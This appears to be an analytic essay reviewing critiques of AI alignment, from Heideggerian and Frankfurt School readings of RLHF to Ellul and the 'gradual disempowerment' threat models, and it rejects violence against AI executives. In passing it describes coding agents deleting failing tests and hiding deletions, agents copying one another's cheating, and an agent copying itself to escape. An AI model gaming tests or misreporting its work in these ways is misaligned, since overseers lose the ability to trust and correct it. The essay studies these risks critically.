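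It is wrong on ordinary moral grounds for a private individual to kill because of his own forecast, whatever the effects. People accept killing in self-defense when an attack is imminent and nothing else can stop it. An AI executive asleep at home is not attacking anyone, and the harm people fear from his company is uncertain and depends on the later decisions of many others. Someone can believe every premise of the argument for AI risk and still reject violence for the same reason they would refuse to kill one patient to give his organs to five others.

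But that reason comes from outside the AI argument, which by itself neither requires nor forbids violence. A person who judges acts only by the number of lives they save has less protection against a terrible conclusion. If he convinced himself that a crime would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, he could multiply by 8 billion people and claim to save 8,000 lives. Nobody could know such a figure, or even whether the crime would raise the risk instead. An enthusiast who thinks AI will end disease could use the same arithmetic to justify a crime against a regulator who delays it. This is a serious objection to letting enormous numbers override every moral rule, and it applies to some longtermists and some of their opponents.

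Yudkowsky and his defenders distinguish lawful force from lawless violence. In a debate with Shapira, an engineer blamed Yudkowsky's words about bombing data centers for the mood behind the attack. Shapira replied that Yudkowsky had never called for lawless violence and that a treaty needs enforcement. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that states do not always use force lawfully. The reader argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament upheld norms that the king was violating, not because Parliament was already part of the state.

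The objection shows that "only states may use force" is too simple as a general rule, but it does not justify a lone attacker. Parliament was an assembly that could claim to speak for others and had rules it could cite. Someone who attacks an executive at home has consulted nobody and is breaking the norm that protects everyone else.

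## Alignment as a form of domination: readings from critical theory and Heidegger

Several academic critics of AI, drawing on the Frankfurt School and Heidegger, distrust even a machine that works as intended. Kaczynski shared that distrust, but unlike him, they don't propose to bring down industry. They think alignment would complete the domination that technology already exercises over people, whereas most people who warn about AI hope alignment will keep it under human control.

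The critics use "domination" to mean, roughly, that people come to want, say and do whatever suits a system of measurement, and that nobody asks what the system is for. This can happen without machines defeating humans in a war.

### From reason to reward

In Horkheimer and Adorno's account, the control of nature spreads to people through measurement. A forest becomes so many cubic meters of timber, and then a worker becomes so many hours of labor. Eventually people regard only calculation as rational and treat the choice of goals as a matter of taste. Someone who thinks this way has no good objection when an employer or a government applies the same calculation to him. *AI Sprints* (2025) applies the argument to scholars who do research with language models, which favor kinds of knowledge that are easy to quantify.

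Alignment looks like the next step because a training procedure needs a number to increase, so engineers have to turn honesty and kindness into contributions to a score. They then work on raising the score and can easily forget to ask who chose it and whose ends it serves. Marxist critics press that last question, and an essay in Triple Ampersand (2026) examines how far questions about alignment make capitalism seem natural.

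Marcuse's point about manufactured wants applies here too. Suppose engineers train a chatbot to give answers that people like. Daily users may come to like the kind of answers it gives, and their high ratings then seem to prove that it shares their values. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) uses Marcuse to explain how generative AI can impose a standard way of working on people whose creative work depends on context and collaboration.

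Alignment researchers who accept the orthogonality thesis agree with part of this. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) compares Bostrom's view with David Hume's, and Horkheimer and Adorno would have shared the premise that calculation cannot supply good ends. These researchers conclude that somebody has to supply them, while the critics think that expressing them as a score repeats the original mistake.

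Whether the objection applies to every alignment method depends on an old dispute about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. According to an essay from the Institute for Social Ecology, the prevailing view is that the book presents the link between reason and domination as irrevocable. If that reading is right, no alignment method could be better than another, and Horkheimer and Adorno's own reasoning would be suspect too. If they meant only that reason turns into domination when people stop asking about ends, an alignment method that leaves ends open to question might escape the objection.

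### The future as an optimization problem

Hecker's Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), gives the most thorough Heideggerian account of the people who study human extinction. Heidegger called behavior "technological" if it treats technology as a neutral tool that people need to master better. Such behavior perpetuates itself, because when a technology does harm, people try to control it, usually with more technology that later needs controlling too.

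Hecker finds this pattern throughout existential risk research. Even an asteroid counts as a technological problem, because people could in principle deflect it. If every disaster is due to lacking the right technology, then "the future of humanity" and "the future of technology" mean almost the same thing. Superintelligence would be the last step, since Bostrom expected a safe one to practically eliminate the risk from asteroids and natural pandemics and reduce many other risks. Hecker compares this to hoping for an artificial Atlas who would carry the world so that people no longer had to. But the people who lived alongside it might hardly be human anymore, so the attempt to save humanity could end it.

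Hecker also argues in the dissertation that AI safety researchers have rediscovered Heidegger's worry without noticing. In a thought experiment, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. Yudkowsky wrote that such a system would neither love nor hate you, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Anders had said much the same of the atomic bomb, which he described as treating a person, a loaf of bread and a forest alike. Hecker concludes that the paperclip machine embodies what Heidegger called enframing.

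On this reading, engineers would have to align a machine's picture of the world before its goals, because nothing would lead a machine that starts from atoms or pixels to pick out human beings as a kind of thing. This was a reasonable concern in 2018. It is less pressing for language models, which learn from human writing how people use the word "person". But a model can understand a concept without being guided by it. For example, a coding agent can explain why deleting tests is dishonest and still delete them.

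Hecker only partly sides with Heidegger, whose approach leads to an impasse. Heidegger thought that even thinking about the future in terms of catastrophe was technological behavior, and he never treated human extinction as a problem in its own right. Anders, a student of Heidegger's, complained in his private notes that in an age of death camps and the bomb, Heidegger wanted to rescue Being when the task was to rescue human beings. Hecker therefore turns to Anders and to Hannah Arendt, another of Heidegger's students, who shared much of his critique of technology but also wanted people to survive.

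Calling existential risk research technological behavior classifies it without showing that anything is wrong with it, since testing a smoke alarm is technological behavior too. Hecker grants that the search for mastery may come simply from a "rather common-sensical" desire to survive.

### Equipment and idols

Shakeri (2026), a data scientist, offers a more recent Heideggerian reading that goes into the mathematics. *The Metaphysics We Train* begins with a standard scoring rule that penalizes a model by the square of its prediction error. If half of a restaurant's customers leave no tip and half leave $10, the best single prediction under this rule is $5, which nobody leaves. Shakeri compares this prediction to what Heidegger called "the They", the anonymous public whose opinions people adopt without making them their own. Shakeri acknowledges that statisticians have methods for describing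 the two groups separately, but thinks these only improve the calculation and don't address whether to calculate at all.

The same goes for ethics. To make a model fair, engineers often minimize its error while capping how differently it treats two groups. Justice then becomes a quantity to trade against accuracy. Shakeri accepts that this is practically important and doesn't call it wrong, but thinks respect for a person may be impossible to trade.

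Shakeri's boldest claim is that alignment is a "pseudo-problem". Shakeri argues that an AI system cannot die, so nothing is at stake for it and it cannot care about anything. People should therefore treat it as equipment, like a hammer, instead of trying to give it values. Shakeri would leave any decision with irreversible consequences to a person who will have to live with them.

This underestimates what equipment can do. One of Shakeri's examples is a hospital algorithm that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. That is an alignment failure in the ordinary sense, because the algorithm's objective left out most of what a hospital is for, and the algorithm didn't need to care about anything to cause it. Thomson, who also reads AI through Heidegger, agrees that today's chatbots don't care about anything, but finds it plausible that an AI system could devise surprising means to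 the ends its programmers gave it. Instrumental convergence requires only that ability. Shakeri also wants engineers to calibrate the machine so that it reliably serves the person responsible for it, which amounts to alignment. And that person can make the final decision only if the machine reports honestly. An engineer who approves an update without knowing that the agent hid a deletion in it hasn't really made the decision to delete.

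Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, follows Ellul instead. He thinks stories about rebellious machines distract people from how machinelike they are becoming. Researchers describe thinking as a series of tasks so that a computer can perform it, and institutions then reorganize work, teaching and justice to fit that description. His best example is finance, where trading algorithms help produce the prices they are supposed to predict.

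Azaïs also finds a contradiction in alignment. People want tools so powerful that nobody understands them, yet imagine that rules and technical fixes will keep these tools in check. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, and take this as a reason not to build such tools. Azaïs instead treats warnings about extinction as part of a myth in which technology is all-powerful. He may be right that the myth helps companies, but he doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. People could become more like machines and then lose control of one. He concludes that the only real choice is whether to treat technology as sacred, but doesn't explain what it would mean to stop treating it that way.

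### What happens to a preference in training

The claim that alignment turns values into a quantity is easiest to check against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a single score. They usually assume that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

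P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people prefer blunt medical advice and 40 prefer gentle advice. The formula gives blunt advice a lead of about 0.4. A chatbot that only maximized the score would be blunt with everyone, including the 40. Engineers usually also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior, which softens this effect. If people split 50 to 50, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Horkheimer and Adorno's complaint therefore fits this case, since the formula turns a disagreement between people into a small difference on one scale. Shakeri's complaint about an averaged voice is less accurate, because maximizing the score favors the majority's choice over a compromise.

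Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the most useful criticism of this practice, because they work on AI and propose replacements. They object to four assumptions: that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, that a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences, and that it is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

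One of their examples is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two lives, which is different from finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Giving each life a single score cannot represent this inability to rank them, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

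A score also leaves out the rater's reasons. A rater may choose the shorter of two answers because it is clearer or because they are in a hurry, and the reward model receives the same information in both cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values such as honesty and helpfulness, so a model that learns only the choices will often guess wrongly about new situations.

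They suggest keeping several values separate for as long as possible and leaving some options unranked. For general-purpose assistants, they would replace preferences with norms that suit the system's role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A medical assistant, for instance, might have to tell patients the truth about a diagnosis even if they would rate a comforting answer higher. This is still alignment, but to norms instead of preferences. A follower of Heidegger could call it more enframing, since engineers would probably have to score answers against the norms, but the change would matter a great deal to the patient.

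Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that general-purpose models have too many possible uses and outputs for anyone to reach a fully aligned end state. No list of norms will therefore cover everything, so whoever writes the norms will have to keep revising them, and the people affected will need a say each time.

### Alignment as a treatment with side effects

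Most of these readings rely on argument alone, but Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, tries to test one by experiment. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist in Japan, has treated sex offenders for two decades. Some learn to explain perfectly why their acts were wrong without becoming less likely to repeat them, and Fukui suspects that alignment does something similar to AI.

The theory comes from Michel Foucault's concept of "pastoral power", or rule through care. The ruler looks after each person as a shepherd looks after each sheep, and the governed come to experience obedience as their own conscience. Fukui sees the same structure in constitutional AI, in which a model checks and revises its own answers against written principles. "Iatrogenesis" is the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

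Each of the 262 experimental runs put four AI agents in a simulated closed facility for seven days. They discussed increasingly uncomfortable subjects and finally voted on whether to expel a member. At every turn, an agent could speak to the group, whisper to one other agent or write a private monologue. Fukui counted the monologues, the sexual words and the "protective" words, and combined them into two indices:

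- **Collective pathology** rises with monologues and sexual words and falls with protective words.
- **Dissociation** rises with monologues and protective words and falls with sexual words.

In 141 of the runs, Fukui used models from four companies and varied the censorship of one agent's remarks on sexual topics. The agents knew about the censorship in some of these runs, and in others it was secret. Collective pathology was higher under secret censorship than under open censorship in seven of eight combinations of model and language.

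The other 121 runs all used Llama 3.3, with one of three levels of instruction: no system prompt, Meta's standard safety prompt, or the standard prompt plus six principles and an order to check every output against them. The table gives the average dissociation score.

| Instructions | Japanese, secret censorship | Japanese, no censorship | English, secret censorship | English, no censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
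| None | −1.69 | −1.30 | −0.23 | −2.41 |
| Standard safety prompt | −0.05 | +0.22 | −0.58 | +0.23 |
| Principles and self-checking added | +1.72 | +1.23 | +1.64 | +1.35 |

In an early sample with secret censorship, 67% of monologues under the heaviest instructions expressed conflict just after the agent had complied in public. None of the English monologues without a system prompt expressed conflict at that point.

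The instructions clearly changed how the agents wrote, but it is much less clear that they made the agents ill. An agent told to check everything it says against ethical principles will naturally write more self-examination and use more protective words, which alone would raise the dissociation score. Fukui devised this score after seeing the pattern it measures, and admits that the data don't rule out harmless explanations.

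The indices also make pathology hard to avoid, as did Marcuse's account of contented workers. They sum to twice the standardized monologue score, so if agents write more monologues, at least one index must rise. Sexual talk raises the score for one disorder and lowers it for the other.

Fukui suspects that the order to self-check pushes agents into dissociation, and writes that the standard safety prompt changed little. The averages don't support this, because without censorship, the standard prompt raised the score more in both languages than the principles and self-checking did.

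The censorship results are weaker than seven out of eight sounds. Each censored group contained one copy of each model, so the four results in each language come from the same conversations and aren't independent. When Fukui compared secret censorship with no censorship, only one of the eight differences survived a correction for multiple tests, and two models did worse in Japanese without any censorship. The uncensored groups also consisted of four copies of one model, so the mix of models might explain some of the differences.

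Above all, Fukui varied prompts and censorship but not training. Every model had already gone through its developer's alignment process, so the experiments can't show what that process does. Fukui concedes this and doesn't want to abandon alignment, but recommends testing agents in groups and in at least two very different languages before release. This is good advice even if Foucault's ideas are irrelevant to it, and Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied one another's cheating, are a better reason to follow it.

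### Telling good alignment from bad

One chatbot might praise every business plan and keep its users talking for as long as possible, while another tells them when a plan is bad and lets them go. If engineers trained both on a score, both belong to enframing on Shakeri's account, which gives no reason to call the second one better. Hecker quotes Habermas, who called Heidegger's habit of ignoring such differences "abstraction by essentialization". Heidegger had described mechanized agriculture and the death camps as essentially the same, and Habermas objected that his "levelling gaze" made even the murder of the Jews look like one event among many.

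Marcuse's theory better explains the difference between the two chatbots, since the first encourages a need for praise and then satisfies it, while the second might help someone form a judgment of their own. Marcuse also thought that technology could help free people if they redesigned it around other values. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* applies that idea in designing AI tools with freelancers.

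The readings differ just as much in what they recommend if companies build the systems anyway. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024) responds to any scholarship that amounts to "technology is bad" by asking, "who is this argument for?" Azaïs has little to offer an engineer, while Shakeri would teach students to recognize problems they shouldn't optimize and systems they shouldn't release. But an engineer who left alignment out because they considered it domination wouldn't free anyone. The coding agent would still pursue a score, but a worse one, and its users would have less control over it.

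Habermas offered a way out in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), an essay addressed partly to Marcuse. He distinguished technical control, in which people act on things to get a result, from communication, in which they give one another reasons to try to reach an understanding. He thought people could not do without technical control, but that it became dangerous when experts applied it to questions people ought to settle by talking.

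This answers much of the charge. Training a coding agent not to delete tests is technical control over a machine. It benefits customers, and nobody is dominated unless the agent has interests of its own. But if a company adds up ratings to decide what a chatbot should tell millions of people about abortion, it uses technical control where people should be arguing. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, people first negotiate the norms and engineers then make the system follow them, which preserves the distinction fairly well.

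Chatbots make the line harder to draw than Habermas could have expected, since engineers control them as objects and people talk to them. If a company trains one to change users' minds, the conversation becomes a means of control, even though it looks like an exchange of reasons. One safeguard is to tell users what the company trained the system to do and let them appeal the system's decisions to a person who can overrule it. Shakeri cites research on such rights of appeal as a sign that some computer scientists already look for justice outside optimization.

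Marcuse would have replied that a chatbot might shape the opinions people bring to the negotiation. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) applies the same doubt to the critics, who can't be certain that AI hasn't shaped their own judgment. Since the doubt applies to everyone, it doesn't entitle critics to overrule users. But it is a reason to include people who rarely use chatbots when deciding what norms chatbots should follow, and to check whether their answers differ from those of daily users.

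## Loss of control without a rogue machine

If chatbots gradually change what people want, people could lose much of their influence over society without any single AI system turning against them. In 1954, a year before John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence", Ellul thought people had already lost it. Several recent writers on AI describe a similar loss of control. They explain how it could happen in more detail than Ellul did, but critics accuse them of repeating his determinism.

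### Ellul's six characteristics

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul gave modern technique six main characteristics. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, goes through them one by one:

- **Automatism:** Once people have calculated which method is most efficient, they adopt it without making a real choice, just as nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3.
- **Self-augmentation:** Each technique creates problems that only more technique can solve. In Heystee's example, computers produced more data than people could handle, so engineers developed software to recognize images and process language.
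- **Monism:** All techniques form a single whole, so people cannot keep the good ones and reject the bad.
- **Necessary linking:** A technique in one field requires techniques in others. Factories needed new methods of selling and drew workers into cities, which then needed urban planning and mass entertainment.
- **Universalism:** Technique spreads to every country and into every part of life, including art.
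- **Autonomy:** Efficiency becomes the standard for judging technique, and neither politics nor traditional morality can overrule it.

Ellul did not think the rise of modern technique was inevitable. He attributed it to five conditions that happened to coincide around 1800, including population growth and a loosening of old social ties. But he thought that once technique had taken hold, it largely determined its own growth.

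The choice of technique is less automatic than Ellul's term "automatism" suggests, because efficiency depends on what people measure. The fastest route to work may not be the cheapest or the safest, and a commuter cannot calculate which of these matters most. Ellul could answer that institutions tend to measure whatever is easiest to count. They often do, but people can correct this habit.

Ellul's monism is harder to defend. He argued that atomic research had to produce the bomb before it could supply electricity. But physicists in Chicago ran a reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, so the war put the bomb ahead of the power station. Canada and Japan later benefited from what other countries had learned while making bombs, but they chose to build nuclear power stations and never built a bomb themselves.

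### Heystee's case against Bostrom

Heystee uses Ellul's account of technique to argue that Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety are warning about something that has already happened. He calls a technology out of control if it works against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. He thinks modern society as a whole fits this definition, because people organize it for efficiency rather than for ends they have chosen. He avoids the word "rogue" because a rogue machine opposes people, while people are drawn into taking part in technique. For example, schools train accountants and doctors to work efficiently, and most of them do so willingly.

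One of three mistakes Heystee finds in the warnings about AI is that Bostrom looks for a particular machine that might escape, and so discusses ways of confining it. Nobody can confine or switch off a whole society's pursuit of efficiency. This is a useful addition to the AI argument, since restricting a coding agent's permissions does nothing about a hospital that judges its doctors by patients per hour. But reforming the hospital wouldn't stop the agent from copying itself to another machine. Heystee accepts this, calling the case for worrying about a rogue AI reasonable and deferring to the experts on how likely one is.

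He also thinks it is a mistake to assume that people can steer AI development toward the benefits and away from the dangers. He expects calls for a pause to have little effect, because each technical development follows from the one before. This objection depends on monism, so it is only as strong as the example of the bomb.

Heystee's most important objection is that the warnings place the loss of control in the future and so suggest that people are in control now. If people have already lost control, how worrying that is depends on whether they can still change course. In 2003 Seoul began tearing down an elevated highway to restore the stream underneath it. A follower of Ellul could say that the planners had only applied a newer technique, but residents who wanted a stream instead of a highway got one. People killed by a superintelligence could not change course. Heystee acknowledges that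 Ellul thought individuals could change society's direction if enough of them took a stand.

### When people change their goals to suit their tools

Heystee also argues that people may not freely choose their ends, because a technological society encourages ends that suit technique. The American political theorist Langdon Winner had already called this process "reverse adaptation" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), meaning that people adjust their ends to fit the means they have.

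Suppose a school introduces a test to find out whether its pupils understand what they read. Teachers start having pupils practice short passages like those in the test, then stop assigning novels because novels don't raise scores. Ten years later, when parents say that a child reads well, they mean that the child has a high score. Reverse adaptation like this differs from reward hacking, where a coding agent cheats on its tests but the engineers still want working software and will be annoyed if they find out. At the school, nobody is annoyed, because everybody now wants high scores.

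Winner thought that large organizations with expensive equipment may similarly look for missions that use it, or encourage demand that they then meet. A company that has just built a data center, for example, has a strong reason to persuade customers that they need more computing.

This idea is hard to test, like Marcuse's account of contented workers, though a record of what people wanted beforehand helps. Even then, a change of goals is not always a loss. A person who takes up the piano to impress friends may end up loving Bach. A change is more worrying if people would have objected to it in advance, or if they can no longer go back.

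### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, base their argument on dependence rather than efficiency. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because none of them can function without people. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and shopping, and also without trying, by doing work that somebody needs. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence could weaken. This could happen even if every AI system were aligned with its owner's wishes.

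In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other jobs. If AI could do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people, it could do the new jobs too. Income would then go to whoever owned the AI systems, and businesses would have less reason to make what everyone else wants. Companies that kept their human staff would lose customers to those that didn't, which is Dafoe's argument about competing states applied to firms. The decline in human work could also begin early, because few people will train for years for a job they expect to disappear.

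Culture has depended on people in another way, because ideas spread only when people believed them and passed them on. A belief that ruins its followers' communities therefore tends to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea might spread however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same personality in other companies' models. But Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so it is a weak example of a culture that no longer depends on people.

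Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards who obey. On November 9, 1989, an East German officer opened the gate at a Berlin border crossing to a huge crowd, without orders. An automated gate would have stayed shut unless somebody had programmed it to open. Kulveit and colleagues also cite "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the government's source of income if people build them first.

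These losses could reinforce one another. If people lost their wages, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could still eat, but they would depend on the government for everything, while it would no longer depend on them for taxes. If they also asked it to protect them from AI propaganda, they would give it power over what they read. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because each attempt to repair one institution puts more strain on another.

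They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, from a worse one, in which people cannot afford necessities because businesses that run on AI outbid them for land and energy.

### A government that stops needing workers

Two changes could be harmless separately but harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from wages and 20 from AI companies, and spends 10 on public clinics. If it closed the clinics, workers would be ill more often and wage tax revenue would fall by 15%, or 12 units. Strikes and protests would cost it another 8. Closing the clinics would therefore save 10 units and cost 20, so even a completely selfish government would keep them open.

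AI then replaces most workers. Taxes on wages now bring in 20 units and AI companies pay 80, so total revenue is unchanged, but the 15% fall in wage taxes would cost the government only 3 units. AI may also help the police predict and contain protests, which would halve the cost of public anger. The table gives the total cost of closing the clinics in each case.

| | Public anger costs 8 | Public anger costs 4 |
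|---|---|---|
| Wages bring in 80 | 20 | 16 |
| Wages bring in 20 | 11 | 7 |

The government gains from closing the clinics only when the cost is below 10, which requires both changes. An economist who looked only at wages and a political scientist who looked only at protests might each conclude that the clinics were safe. The two changes are also likely to happen together, because a strike by unemployed people does the government little harm.

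The example leaves out decency. A government that cared about its patients would keep the clinics open in all four cases. If AI made the government ten times richer, the clinics would cost only 1% of its revenue, and it might keep paying for them out of habit. But the patients would then depend on its goodwill.

The treatment of pensioners is a good reason to doubt the bleakest version of this argument. Most pensioners have no wages to tax and no job to strike from, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No government has yet been in a position where it needs hardly any of its citizens to work, so there is no direct evidence of how it would treat them.

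### Other accounts of a slow loss

Christiano's 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like" describes a slow failure that begins when people train AI systems to improve what they can measure. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than the number of actual crimes. At first both numbers fall. As the systems get better at lowering the reported number, they may discourage victims from reporting, and officials who rely on the reports will think that crime is falling. Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence for themselves, and that many of them might fail at once. His account therefore combines a gradual loss of control with the usual AI risk argument's concern about dangerous agents. Gradual disempowerment does not require such agents.

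In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classified large-scale AI risks by who would be responsible, and in some of their cases no particular person would be. One of these is the "production web", in which companies automate their management to work faster, then trade mostly with other automated companies because human partners slow them down. Eventually these companies supply one another with everything they need. Their profits no longer depend on the welfare of workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to avoid harming people. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He put most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, so readers can check part of his forecast fairly soon, which they can't do with comparable claims in Ellul.

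The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls her version "accumulative" risk. In her scenario, AI-driven manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic trouble and loss of rights gradually weaken society until it collapses under a series of events it might once have survived. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in the same way, as small disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Its example is gradual disempowerment, which fits the definition poorly because the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a critical event, and the people in it might never be able to say when they lost control.

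### What Ellul adds and what he lacks

The newer accounts are mostly about whether institutions will keep giving people what they want, while Ellul and Winner also ask where those wants come from. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes preferences, but this matters less to their argument than to Ellul's. His theory helps explain why people might lose their influence without objecting, since they may have come to judge their lives by the same standard of efficiency that their employers use.

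Ellul also had less faith in human participation than Kulveit and colleagues, who regard a government official's discretion as a safeguard that AI could remove. He thought training had already reduced most officials to applying a procedure. If he was right, replacing them with AI would change less than Kulveit and colleagues fear. The officer who opened the Berlin gate is evidence against Ellul, but thousands of obedient officials had helped keep that border closed for 28 years.

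Ellul's six characteristics apply to a tractor as well as to a language model, whereas Kulveit and colleagues can explain what is new about AI. In a later book, *The Technological System*, Ellul compared technology to a cancer, which grows inside a living body and cannot survive without it. He thought technology depended on society in the same way. Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that AI ends this dependence, so that an economy could keep growing after it had stopped supporting people.

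The remedies differ too. According to Elwell, Ellul put his hope in individuals, small groups and local initiatives, and thought that national politics would draw reformers into the technical system. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They admit that limits on AI would mostly buy time, because companies and countries could gain by evading them. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. The small groups Ellul favoured have no power to tax a multinational company or negotiate with China.

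### Resistance and determinism

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. of technological determinism. He mainly objects that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that reduces it. If AI destroys jobs, the unemployed may strike, vote for new laws or sabotage data centers, and any of these could slow AI down. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

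He adds that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A false rumor that a bank is failing can make its customers withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Likewise, people who expect superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before anyone builds it. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers, for example, might soften job losses.

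Jedlička is right that resistance gets little space in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses protest mainly as something an AI-equipped state could prevent. But Kulveit and colleagues write that people can still intervene, and they suggest how, so their argument is a conditional warning rather than strict determinism.

His historical examples also support them more than he recognizes. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Workers later achieved much more with unions and strikes. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Hollywood's writers had this advantage when they won limits on the use of AI in 2023. If AI made strikers unnecessary, they would lose the most effective form of resistance in his examples. They could still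 vote, but they would be wise to use their other advantages before losing them.

Whether resistance prevents disempowerment depends on how strong it is. In an invented example, AI takes away 6% of people's remaining influence each year and resistance restores 4%, so people still lose half their influence in about 34 years. If resistance restored the full 6%, they would lose none. Jedlička shows that the newer accounts neglect resistance, but he doesn't show that it would be strong enough to prevent disempowerment.

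He accepts that disempowerment might proceed much as Kulveit and colleagues describe for a long time before people revolted, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also says his framework is not a complete predictive model. At present, it would fit almost any future in which AI's progress slowed, sped up, reversed or differed between countries. His account avoids determinism but is harder to test than the ones he criticizes.

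Ellul himself left some room for the feedback that Jedlička misses. In *The Technological System* he wrote that technology is not a closed system and tends to produce its own brakes as well as accelerators. He thought this was the most uncertain part of his account.

### Whether a minority is in control

Marxian critics make nearly the opposite objection. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and described an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories. These critics replied that a small number of executives and governments control AI, and that the rest of humanity never had any control to lose.

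They explain the fear of AI agents as animism, the belief that objects have a life and will of their own. Most people find it easier to imagine that a chatbot has intentions than to study how it works, and many reacted to home computers the same way in the 1980s. Marx wrote of the "demonic power" of factory machinery, but he knew that the factory had an owner. Winner, despite his interest in reverse adaptation, also insisted that "behind modernization are always the modernizers".

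The charge of animism fits Ellul's style better than it fits the AI arguments. He often wrote as if technique could act and decide. Heystee says Ellul did not mean this literally, and rewrites many of his sentences so that people perform the actions. A coding agent doesn't have to be alive or conscious to delete failing tests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment doesn't even require such an agent, because companies and officials following their own incentives are enough to produce it.

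The objection about control is stronger. Governments fund AI research and restrict the export of chips, and companies decide what to train and when to release it. The sentence "humanity is losing control" puts a chief executive and a poorly paid worker who labels training data in the same position. Ellul would not have denied that powerful people benefit, and Elwell notes that Ellul traced much of the early growth of technique to the bourgeoisie's pursuit of profit.

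But a person can have far more influence than anyone else and still not control the result. In Scott Alexander's example of the polluted lake, each owner controls only a filter, not the lake. The Marxian critics cite Neom, the high-tech region planned by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia, as evidence that individuals direct AI development. His government has since scaled back the plans for Neom's main city. He chose the project, but that was not enough to get it built as he wanted.

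The remedy depends on which account is right. If a minority controls AI, the public can demand a share of that control. In 2022, protests in San Francisco persuaded the city to reverse a decision that would have let the police use robots to kill. Unlike an AI company, the police department had no rival that would have replaced it for giving up the robots. If competition is the main cause, a company taken over by citizens might just fall behind its rivals. Both causes are probably at work, since executives make real choices but cannot ignore their rivals for long.

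Kulveit and colleagues argue that the owners could lose control too, because AI systems would make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to check. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its enormous wealth. The example shows that wealth does not guarantee power, but it is weaker evidence that owners would lose power to machines, because the aristocrats lost theirs to other people.

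### Measuring disempowerment

Researchers have begun trying to measure how AI affects people's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a large study of real conversations with AI assistants. In some conversations, the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seemed to follow word for word. Some users also treated the AI as an authority. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in conversations that users chose to give feedback on. The cause is uncertain, and a change in which users gave feedback might explain part of the increase.

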